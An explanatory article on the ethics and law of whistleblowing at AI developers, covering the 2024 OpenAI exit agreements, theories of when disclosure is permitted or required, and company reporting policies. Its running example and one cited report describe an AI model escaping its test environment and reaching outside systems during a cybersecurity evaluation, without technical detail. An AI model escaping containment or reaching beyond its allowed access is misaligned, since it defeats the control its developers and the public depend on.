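# Whistleblowing at AI Developers: When Insiders Should Disclose Dangerous Systems, and to Whom

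## What AI whistleblowing is and whom an insider can tell

AI whistleblowing occurs when someone inside a company that develops artificial intelligence discloses non-public information about danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it. The subject became widely known in 2024, when former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, objected to contracts that kept them from criticising it. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models (statutes that use the term add thresholds of computing power and revenue). These companies, and the states that host them, each gain by being first, which gives them a motive to compromise on safety. An insider may learn that a model is dangerous long before a regulator or a journalist could, and then has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom.

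### What counts as whistleblowing

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of whistleblowing. *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) describes it as a practice in which a member of a legitimate organisation voluntarily reports alleged wrongdoing inside it, intending that someone should correct it. Members include subcontractors, consultants and people who have left. The report can be open or anonymous, and it can go to someone inside or outside the organisation. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) sets out Peter Jubb's narrower definition of 1999, which requires an external recipient who could remedy the wrong and requires the information to enter the public domain. Under Jubb's definition, a researcher who takes alarming test results to the company's board has not blown the whistle.

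The wider version suits AI developers better, with some stretching. From here on, "insider" means an employee, former employee, contractor or invited tester with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems. The definition includes testers because outsiders do much of the serious testing, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An insider can disclose a danger as well as a wrong, since much of what worries AI researchers breaks no rule. According to Ceva and Bocchiola, when the word "whistleblower" entered public debate, journalists already used it for professionals who reported hazards in the design of a product.

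A public warning, by contrast, is an insider's published judgement that a company or a technology is dangerous, and it reveals no confidential facts. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Kevin Roose reported in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Leike revealed nothing about any particular model. Public exits have continued, including that of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Such a warning keeps the insider from breaking confidentiality rules but gives outsiders very little to check.

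Whistleblowing can be hard to distinguish from leaking for gain, because whistleblowers are sometimes paid too. Jubb contrasts the whistleblower with the informer, who trades an accusation for a personal benefit such as a shorter sentence. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). A better test than money is what the recipient wants the information for. A regulator that pays for a tip can act on the wrongdoing, whereas a competitor that pays for a training method wants to copy it.

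Espionage means gathering or passing secrets for another state's benefit. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed US surveillance programmes in 2013, said he had neither sold secrets nor partnered with a foreign government, but officials still called his actions treasonous. Delmas argues that motive matters less here than people suppose, because it shows whether someone was loyal, while whether the act was justified depends on its effects. An AI researcher might send the same file, out of the same worry, to a committee of the national legislature or to a foreign ministry, and the consequences could differ.

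### The possible recipients

The recipient is the person or body to whom the insider makes the disclosure. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, sort recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, where "public" takes in everybody who is neither of the first two. An insider deciding whom to tell needs a finer list. In rough order of distance from the company, the candidates are these:

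1. A manager, or another internal channel such as a safety team or a hotline. OpenAI's spokesperson said in 2024 that the company had an anonymous integrity hotline.
2. The board, which can overrule the chief executive, at least on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within days and most of the board resigned.
3. A lawyer or other adviser. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and act only on instructions, so telling one changes nothing at the company by itself. Other advisers generally owe no such duty.
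4. A regulator or prosecutor, the usual external channel, meaning a route to an authority outside the company.
5. A legislator or a legislative committee, which can hold hearings and change the law.
6. The press and the public. Nobody can take the information back afterwards, and competitors read it along with everyone else.
7. A foreign state, whose officials may share the insider's concern about safety and may also want the technology.
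8. An international body, such as an agency of the United Nations, which answers to many governments at once.

Going outside the company is not always riskier for an insider. A private talk with a lawyer, for example, is usually safer than a complaint to one's own manager. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, and whether a disclosure qualifies often depends on who received it. Company promises can also leave out some recipients. OpenAI has stated that it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson and colleagues observe that the statement does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

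### Why insiders matter, and why they stay quiet

Developers train and test models well before they sell them, and the leading companies have models more capable than any they have released. Test results, internal incidents and the reasons for going ahead mostly stay inside the company. Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped create a model will have both the information and the expertise to identify its risks. Audits, mandatory safety tests and incident reports could narrow this information gap, but Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain a key source however good those tools become, because financial regulators still depend on tips even though finance has far more rules than AI. Wilson and colleagues add that governments employ few people who could interpret any evidence they obtained.

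Inside knowledge is often partial, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model, in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Kokotajlo had heard this from others. Microsoft denied it and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. Readers of the article couldn't tell who was right, and outsiders are usually in the same position on such questions.

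Contracts are a major reason insiders stay quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the company's secrets, and nearly every technology company has one. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Such contracts can silence people even when a court would not enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reports because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Wilson and colleagues give quotations from the survey but no counts, so we know that some AI employees hold such beliefs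 but not how many.

Pay is the second pressure. Frontier developers give staff much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so holders usually wait for the company to arrange a sale, called a tender offer, and the company decides who may take part. This problem has continued since the events of 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock-market listing. Ho complained quite freely about the valuation, so his case is evidence that the equity is still locked up, not that it silenced him. Unpaid testers have no equity to lose, but a developer can cut off their access to its models.

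Immigration status adds to the risk for some researchers. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, needs an employer to sponsor them. If they lose the job, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Researchers also have few other companies to work for, and those companies will be reluctant to trust someone who has disclosed another company's secrets.

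All of this makes it easy to threaten retaliation without mentioning it. Retaliation is any harm done to someone for a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or blacklisting, and some forms leave no trace. Another respondent in the survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, a critic of his former colleagues' campaign, made much the same prediction in remarks reprinted in the blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* (2024). He wrote that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers claimed a right to reveal what they heard. Achiam thought the field already had a workable arrangement in which staff could voice their fears about AI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves, but OpenAI's exit paperwork contradicted this.

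### The OpenAI exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on May 17, 2024 the terms of the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they already owned and which for many was worth millions of dollars.

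Piper's follow-up for Vox on May 22 drew on hundreds of pages of documents to show how OpenAI applied the terms. A separation letter gave leavers 60 days to sign a release or forfeit their units, and most signed. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A third refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him no way to sell his shares. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could join a tender offer and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. An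 employment lawyer whom Piper consulted called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Kokotajlo did not sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He says that he urged Altman in 2023 to put more time and money into safety, and that Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reproduces a statement in which he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision. He told Roose that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives approximately $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues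 give "nearly $2 million".

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. On May 18, Altman conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. The documents in Piper's second article made his claim not to have known hard to accept. Altman had signed the founding documents, which granted powers over equity, on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

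On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report published by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority" of past employees rather than all of them.

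Kokotajlo kept his equity under the terms of that message. Piper's first article had said that he had to surrender it, and the company said that it had never taken anyone's. Both accounts make sense if the 60 days ran from his departure, because a period that began in April could not have ended before May 31, and OpenAI had backed down by then. So there is no known case of the company carrying out the threat, and it had little need to because so many people signed.

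Vox noted that OpenAI's retreat did not include a promise to keep critics in its tender offers. The company said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell and that it did not expect this to change. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI changed its own policy, but the law still allowed any developer to propose such terms. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn.

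### The running example

The running example is an invented case in which a researcher at a US frontier developer reads test results for an unreleased model. During the test, the model left its closed environment and reached an outside computer system. The researcher's managers have seen the same results, judge the risk acceptable, and continue training the model. The company has not clearly broken any law.

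Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, through a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Some US law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even where no one has broken a rule, but the federal statute that uses this standard covers government employees and not the staff of private companies.

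Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical developer that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards, and misstates the test results in public. The running example is harder because nobody in it has lied. An insider who catches a company in a false statement can report it, and the recipient can check the statement against the record. In the running example, the researcher disagrees about risk with managers who read the same evidence. The managers may know something the researcher doesn't, perhaps that engineers have already closed the gap the model used. But they also have a product to finish and rivals to beat, which is a reason to give their lack of concern less weight. People outside the company can't judge who is right because they don't have the results.

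## When disclosure is permitted and when it is required

The researcher in the running example has to act before anyone settles who is right about the risk. Philosophers ask separately whether an insider may disclose and whether an insider must, because many good acts, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, are permissible but not required. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, adds the prior question of why disclosure should need a justification at all. Boot also asks whether speaking up goes beyond the call of duty, since employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison.

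### Preventing harm

The standard theory comes from Richard De George, a business ethicist who developed it while writing about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. He reasoned that an employee who can prevent serious harm to the public has good reason to do so, but should first give the company a chance to fix the problem. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineers, lists his five conditions, which in shortened form are these:

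1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior, made the objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or has used as many as the danger to others and the employee's own safety make reasonable.
4. The employee has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
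5. The employee has good grounds for expecting that disclosure will probably prevent the harm, and that the cost of disclosing will be reasonable.

According to the legal-research website LLRX, an employee who meets the first three conditions may disclose, and one who meets all five must. The two extra conditions prevent the duty from requiring pointless sacrifice. LLRX notes that managers will almost certainly deny wrongdoing, so an employee needs very strong evidence. When all five conditions hold, speaking up is "minimally decent Samaritanism", roughly the help that any decent person gives a stranger when helping requires little sacrifice.

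De George makes evidence a condition only of the duty to disclose, so someone who has complained all the way up to the board may go public without documents. Kumar and Santoro, writing about leaks of government secrets in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, make evidence a condition of permission too. They want whistleblowers to be as informative as the audience needs, to disclose nothing they know to be false, and to back their claims with documents that would pass a fact-check. Their stricter rule suits whistleblowing at AI developers better, since a false alarm can hurt a company and make people slower to believe the next warning.

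### Complicity

Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the US space shuttle's booster rockets. The evening before the shuttle Challenger was launched in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers advised against the launch because cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Their managers looked at the same data and overruled them. The shuttle broke apart after take-off, and all seven people aboard died. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

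Davis finds three paradoxes. The paradox of burden is that De George likens the duty to helping a stranger at little sacrifice, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers have no harm left to prevent. When Boisjoly testified, the crew were already dead. He could still stop others from falsifying the record, but calling a false record a "harm" makes the word mean little more than "wrong". The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about. An employee who knows this will rarely have good reason to expect success, and so will rarely have a duty to blow the whistle.

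Davis therefore derives the duty "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). The duty falls on voluntary members of a legitimate organisation who learn something through their work there. They must believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal what they know. They do not have to show that disclosure will succeed. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, also bases a duty on complicity, for civil servants who know of government wrongdoing.

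In the published reply, *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) argues that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard view or misreadings of its model cases, including the Challenger and the Pinto. De George can easily answer the paradox of missing harm. If his conditions are sufficient for a duty but not necessary, a case without harm falls outside the theory and doesn't refute it. The paradox of failure is harder to answer. A defender of De George can accept that the duty is rare, but then the theory has little to offer most people who face the choice.

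Kline's main objection to complicity theory is that it cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, eliminate jobs and reduce shareholder value. Accepting that damage makes sense if the public is protected from harm in return, but much less sense if the purpose is to keep an employee's conscience clean. Still, why the public should protect whistleblowers is a separate question from why an insider should speak. Preventing harm could justify the protection even if the insider's reason to speak is to avoid complicity.

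### A duty that comes with the job

In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) doubts that either theory can produce a duty. He invites readers to sell their houses and cars and send the money to starving people, which he says would save more lives than any whistleblower ever saved. Nobody does this, so people who tell insiders to ruin themselves for the public hold others to a rule they don't follow themselves. Some engineering ethicists soften the duty by letting obligations to one's family override it. Bouville mocks the result as a duty that is "always mandatory except when it is not". He also complains that the same writers call whistleblowers heroes, when a hero by definition does more than duty demands.

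The comparison with famine relief works better against De George than against Davis, because readers who keep their houses did not cause the famine, whereas an AI researcher may have trained the dangerous model. Also, most people's failure to do something is weak evidence that they have no duty to do it. Bouville's complaint about hidden losses is stronger, because an ethical theory that ignores the insider's own losses will give advice that few people can follow.

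Ceva and Bocchiola agree that whistleblowing is not a duty when it is an individual's act of dissent, however praiseworthy, but they think it becomes one when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. Their companion article, *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), contrasts "extrema ratio" (last resort) views, which treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, with "deontic" (duty-based) views, which treat it as an ordinary part of answering for how the organisation works and a way for the organisation to correct itself. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, they add that oversight of an institution belongs primarily to its own members.

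If they are right, much of the burden moves from the individual to the employer. A company that expects its staff to report problems has to give them a way to do so, and a researcher who raises a worrying test result is doing their job, much like an aircraft mechanic who reports a cracked part. This removes some of the heroism that bothers Bouville. The theory's support for disclosure outside the company is less certain. A public institution owes the public an account of what it does, but a private developer's managers answer mainly to its owners. Applying the theory to them requires arguing that a company whose product could endanger everyone owes the public an account too.

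*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) criticises a related theory that Ceva developed with Maria Paola Ferretti. The article argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, not become a common way of holding colleagues to account. It also objects that the theory does not adequately distinguish degrees of involvement in wrongdoing, which matters in hierarchical organisations. At an AI developer, the person who approves a training run and the person who maintains its data storage would seem to have quite different duties.

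### Promises and loyalty

Boot (2017), in *Classified public whistleblowing*, holds that publishing classified government documents is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning wrong unless something weightier justifies it, because it breaks a promise, breaches the obligations of a role and fails to respect how a democracy has allocated power. Boot thinks disclosure can still be justifiable if it concerns grave government wrongdoing and the person has exhausted other channels and takes steps to minimise harm. An AI researcher who reveals a company's test results also breaks a promise and perhaps breaches the obligations of a role. But the case against the researcher is weaker because no electorate gave the company its power to keep secrets.

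Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, replies that one could just as well call whistleblowing pro tanto right, and that this would also be a mistake. The dispute matters in close cases, where the presumption against disclosure decides the outcome. If disclosure is wrong until someone justifies it, a researcher who can't tell whether the danger is real should stay quiet. Without that presumption, the researcher has to weigh the danger against the damage disclosure would do, and can't treat silence as the safe choice.

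An employee's promise of silence has limited moral force. Delmas argues that a promise's moral weight depends partly on its content. A gangster who swears to keep quiet about his boss's murder of a colleague, for example, has no duty to keep his word. She also writes of promises made freely, whereas OpenAI's departing employees signed under a threat to their vested equity. A promise to protect an ordinary product plan, made on joining, has more moral force than a promise never to criticise the company, made within 60 days of leaving.

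A duty of loyalty is harder to define than a contractual duty. The moral philosopher Sissela Bok saw breach of loyalty as part of what makes whistleblowing distinctive, since whistleblowers "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work" (*Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, 1980). In *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing*, she describes professionals as caught between their loyalties and their obligation to protect the public's health, privacy and welfare. She takes both seriously and offers guidance for choosing between them.

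Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, denies that employees owe their companies any loyalty. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) argues that people owe loyalty only in relationships that ask them to make sacrifices and expect nothing back, and that employment is not such a relationship. He concludes that a whistleblower betrays nobody. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, Duska thinks the real conflict is between what whistleblowers owe society and what they owe themselves, since they can expect reprisals.

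Duska's conclusion is easier to accept about a company than about the people who work there. Kumar and Santoro count loyalty to colleagues among the reasons against disclosure, and a researcher may have worked for years with people whose jobs and reputations a disclosure would damage. Larmer, a philosopher at the University of New Brunswick, argues instead that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Someone who stops a company from causing a disaster may be acting in its interests, though its managers may disagree at the time.

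Many AI researchers might say they are loyal to their company's mission of building AI safely. Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, would call this a confusion, because a person can be loyal only to people or groups, not to principles. In their terms, a researcher who discloses to serve the mission is acting on principle against the demands of loyalty. If Duska is right that employees don't owe loyalty to companies, the researcher faces less of a conflict than they may feel.

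### State secrets

Some AI insiders may hold state secrets as well as company ones, for example if a government classifies a model's test results. Delmas examines why disclosing classified information would be wrong in a democracy, and finds most of the usual explanations inadequate. The argument from broken promises fails for the reason above. An unpatriotic motive does not make an act wrong. The harm officials predict often does not occur. The US government said that the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, would endanger troops, but Delmas reports that no evidence ever supported this claim. Leaks do reduce trust in government, but she sees no reason to regret losing trust that a government did not deserve.

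Her own explanation is that the leaker engages in "political vigilantism". Ordinary vigilantes take over the work of the police. She draws on the legal scholar Youngjae Lee's theory that spies and traitors attack the institutions a state uses to protect itself. A political vigilante crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. In a democracy this is presumptively wrong, because the leaker overrides the citizens' collective choice of who decides what stays secret.

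Delmas thinks the public's need to know can outweigh that wrong, subject to three constraints:

- The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- The leaker should take serious precautions to minimise harm, including careful choice of recipients and careful editing.

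Delmas treats these requirements as guidelines that hold other things being equal, not as a strict test. Edward Snowden went outside the National Security Agency without first complaining up the chain of command. Delmas excuses him because Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had gone through the proper channels years earlier and was later charged under the Espionage Act. Boot requires a leak to reveal grave wrongdoing, whereas Delmas thinks it can be enough to reveal a policy that the public does not know about and should be debating.

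Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, is much less willing to excuse leakers. By Kumar and Santoro's account, he argues that nobody elected or appointed the leaker to decide what the public should know, and that leaks damage the trust any organisation needs to function. He also argues that leakers never have all the relevant information, so they can't foresee the consequences or know what constraints the decision-makers faced. Kumar and Santoro answer that this asks too much, because every choice under uncertainty rests on partial information. In their view, strong evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can outweigh the gaps in the leaker's knowledge.

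That answer supports Snowden's disclosure more than it supports disclosure by the researcher in the running example, who has no evidence of a crime. Sagar's argument about partial knowledge applies to companies as well as states, so it counts against the researcher too. His argument about elections does not apply to companies, because nobody elected the managers either, and a researcher who takes the results to a public authority hands the decision to people with a better democratic claim to make it.

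### Harm that has not happened yet

These theories were developed around dangers that engineers understood fairly well. Boisjoly's team knew that hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes because none has happened, so an insider has to argue from test results that one could happen.

Evidence that something happened is different from evidence that it is dangerous. In the running example, computer logs could prove to almost any impartial observer that the model left its test environment, but not that it, or a more capable successor, will go on to do serious harm. Experts who accept every fact about the test could still disagree about the danger. If De George's condition requires convincing an impartial observer of the danger itself, insiders at AI developers will almost never meet it. A fairer standard would require firm proof of the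 event, plus enough reason for concern that a competent outsider would want to investigate. Insiders can also meet Kumar and Santoro's rule about evidence more easily if they present the test results as fact and their estimate of the danger as opinion.

There is a good argument for caution, though. Suppose twenty researchers read the same results and each honestly estimates the risk. The one who discloses is likely to be the one with the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty estimates is likely to be too high. Sincere conviction is therefore not enough to justify disclosure. A worried researcher should find out how many well-informed colleagues share the worry, and ask those who don't for their reasons.

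When outsiders can't check a danger for themselves, they tend to judge the person reporting it. Kumar and Santoro propose a harm test for motives, under which blowing the whistle is provisionally justifiable if whistleblowers expect to lose more by it than they gain. They admit that the test is not sufficient, and that it looks redundant when a selfish disclosure brings criminals to justice. Awkwardly, the test would also make disclosures harder to justify if a law paid whistleblowers well or protected them fully, even though the evidence would be the same.

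A different problem arises when the possible harm is very large but unlikely. TU Delft's version of De George's conditions requires that the product "will" do serious harm, and The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* requires evidence of "a serious and likely danger". An insider who read the second condition literally would keep quiet about a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Yet a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people means a thousand deaths on average, many more than a car defect that is certain to kill twenty. It would be strange if an insider could disclose the defect but had to keep quiet about the larger risk.

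But if only probability multiplied by harm matters, anyone could justify a disclosure by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people also amounts to a thousand expected deaths, and nobody can tell whether the chance of something unprecedented is one in a million or one in a billion. Bok's 1980 essay suggests a limit. She wanted the danger to be concrete and fairly immediate, to distinguish a whistleblower's alarm from a gloomy prophecy. A small probability should count when it rests on something specific that the insider has seen, such as a model leaving its test environment. A researcher who simply believes that advanced AI will end badly can warn the public without revealing any secrets.

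De George's condition about success also needs rewording for risks of this kind. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, it will probably not happen whatever the insider does, so disclosure cannot "probably prevent" it and can at most make it less likely. For the same reason, most justified warnings about small risks will look mistaken afterwards. Bouville notes that people pity an employee who loses a job over a product that turns out to be safe, and he regards whistleblowing that achieves nothing as the wrong decision. But if people judge warnings about rare disasters by what happened next, they will condemn nearly everyone who gives one, including those who were right to. It makes more sense to judge insiders by what they had reason to believe at the time.

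Davis's theory is easier to apply under uncertainty in one respect, because taking a reckless risk can be wrong even if no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong. An insider applying the theory has to judge whether the company is being reckless, and can sometimes do so without knowing whether harm will result.

The duty that complicity creates depends on the part an insider played in building or testing the system. A researcher who trained the model has contributed directly to whatever it does. An invited tester has not built anything, but the company may use the tester's work to reassure others, and a tester who says nothing about this has also contributed. Resigning does not remove the duty, because the researcher's past work remains in the model. On Davis's theory, a builder who believes the project is seriously wrong may therefore have to speak out as well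 as leave.

### Applying the theories to the running example

The theories agree most about what the researcher should do inside the company. Under De George's conditions, the researcher cannot yet go outside, because only the managers, not the board, have heard the objection, unless the danger is so urgent that going through every internal step would be unreasonable. On Ceva and Bocchiola's view, if it extends to private companies, the researcher is obliged to report internally straight away. The researcher owes colleagues an honest account of what the test showed, even without proof of catastrophe.

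Suppose the board hears the objection and sides with the managers. De George would permit disclosure outside the company if a modest chance of grave harm counts as serious harm, which on a sensible reading it does. Boot's and Delmas's conditions concern classified documents, but they can be extended to company secrets. Boot's conditions would then rule out publishing the results because the company has done nothing gravely wrong, while Delmas's would allow it because the public has good reason to debate whether a company should keep training a model that has escaped its test environment. Before publishing, the researcher would have to remove anything that could help someone repeat the escape, such as details of the security flaw.

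The theories differ most about whether the researcher has a duty to disclose. De George would probably say no, because the researcher's documents may not convince an impartial observer of the danger and the researcher has little reason to expect that anyone outside will stop the training. For Davis, the chance of success doesn't matter. A researcher who helped to build the model must disclose what happened if continuing the training is seriously wrong, but has no such duty if the managers have made a reasonable judgement. Bouville would leave the choice to the researcher, and Duska would not count loyalty to the company as a reason for staying silent.

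Much therefore depends on whether a company does wrong when it exposes people to a small risk of catastrophe without asking them. Oxford University Press's summary mentions another view, that whistleblowing is justifiable whenever it increases people's autonomy. On that view, the researcher has a strong case even if the managers' estimate is correct, because the people who bear the risk currently have no say in it. Someone who thinks companies may impose small risks for large benefits, as car makers do, will side with the managers unless the managers have been careless. If the managers had told a regulator that the model never left its test environment, the dispute would be much narrower, because Boot and Davis could then point to a clear wrong.

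## The case for telling the company first

According to most theories of whistleblowing, the researcher in the running example should tell the company before anyone outside it, and there are also practical reasons to do so. The colleagues who built the test are most likely to notice if the researcher has misread it. One of them may know that the test environment was set up wrongly, or that two earlier models did the same thing and nobody noticed at the time. A regulator would first have to get the logs and then find someone who could read them.

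The company can also act sooner than anybody else. A manager can stop a training run or cut off a model's network access the same afternoon, without a hearing or a court order. An internal report also reveals nothing to outsiders. The test results in the running example describe a way out of a closed environment, and attackers would want that information.

Another argument for telling the company first is that it protects candour. Safety work depends on people writing down half-formed worries, including ones that make the company look bad. If a colleague might pass such a note to a newspaper, its author will word it more carefully or not write it at all, and the company will know less about its own models. Joshua Achiam's prediction that product teams would shut safety researchers out of sensitive meetings reflects a similar concern. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety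 frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees as a risk even when the company itself invited the outsider. But nobody seems to have measured the effect at an AI developer, and employees who fear their own managers also censor themselves. The argument is therefore strongest for companies that treat their internal critics well.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, collects it in *AI Companies*. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This could be because reports catch problems early, or because well-run firms get more reports and also break fewer laws. In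 a survey of over 1,200 companies, a third of those that had lost money to misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. Both findings mainly concern ordinary corporate misconduct, which is easier to recognise than a dangerous model.

### How a good channel works

Telling the company only helps if the report reaches someone who is able and willing to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks grades nine AI companies, lists 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy. Most come from an international standard, guidelines for business and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Under a policy with the main features, a report would go roughly like this:

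1. The insider files a report, anonymously if they like, through an outside contractor's service. Investigators can send questions back without learning who the reporter is.
2. Someone independent, ideally attached to the board, confirms receipt within seven days. Complaints about senior executives have their own route, such as a direct line to a board committee.
3. Investigators who understand AI, and who don't work for the department concerned, examine the evidence.
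4. Within three months the reporter hears what the company found and did, and can appeal to an independent reviewer or a board committee.
5. The company checks for retaliation for at least a year afterwards.

Three months is reasonable for an accounting fraud but much too long for the running example, where training may be over by then. Anonymity also offers less protection than it seems to if only six people have read the test results.

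Companies have selfish reasons to run such a channel well. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to corporate clients, warns that slow responses frustrate whistleblowers and make them more likely to report outside the company. The US Justice Department also pays only for information it does not already have, which gives employees a reason to go to the department first. Debevoise recommends protecting the reporter's identity, putting AI expertise on the investigating team, and explaining to reporters the costs and competing considerations behind a decision. The researcher in the running example may need that explanation most, since the managers' reasons could settle the matter or turn out to be weak.

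### What the developers have published

Of the five US developers the institute graded, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy by June 2026. The scores below are the institute's averages for policy quality.

| Company | What the public can read | Score out of 10 | A notable weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework; its general policy is internal | 5.7 | No separate channel for complaints about senior executives |
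| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Outsiders cannot check the internal policies |
| OpenAI | A 13-page general policy | 5.4 | Safety concerns do not lead to a formal investigation |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | The company enforces a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | Brief statements | 1.0 | Covers only breaches of law |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not graded | Not graded |

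The institute relied on published documents and the companies' own survey answers, and gave zero wherever it found no information. A low score can therefore reflect a company's secrecy rather than a bad channel. The small gaps between the top three mean very little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous messaging, although OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a hotline that offers it. Full marks on that item would lift OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

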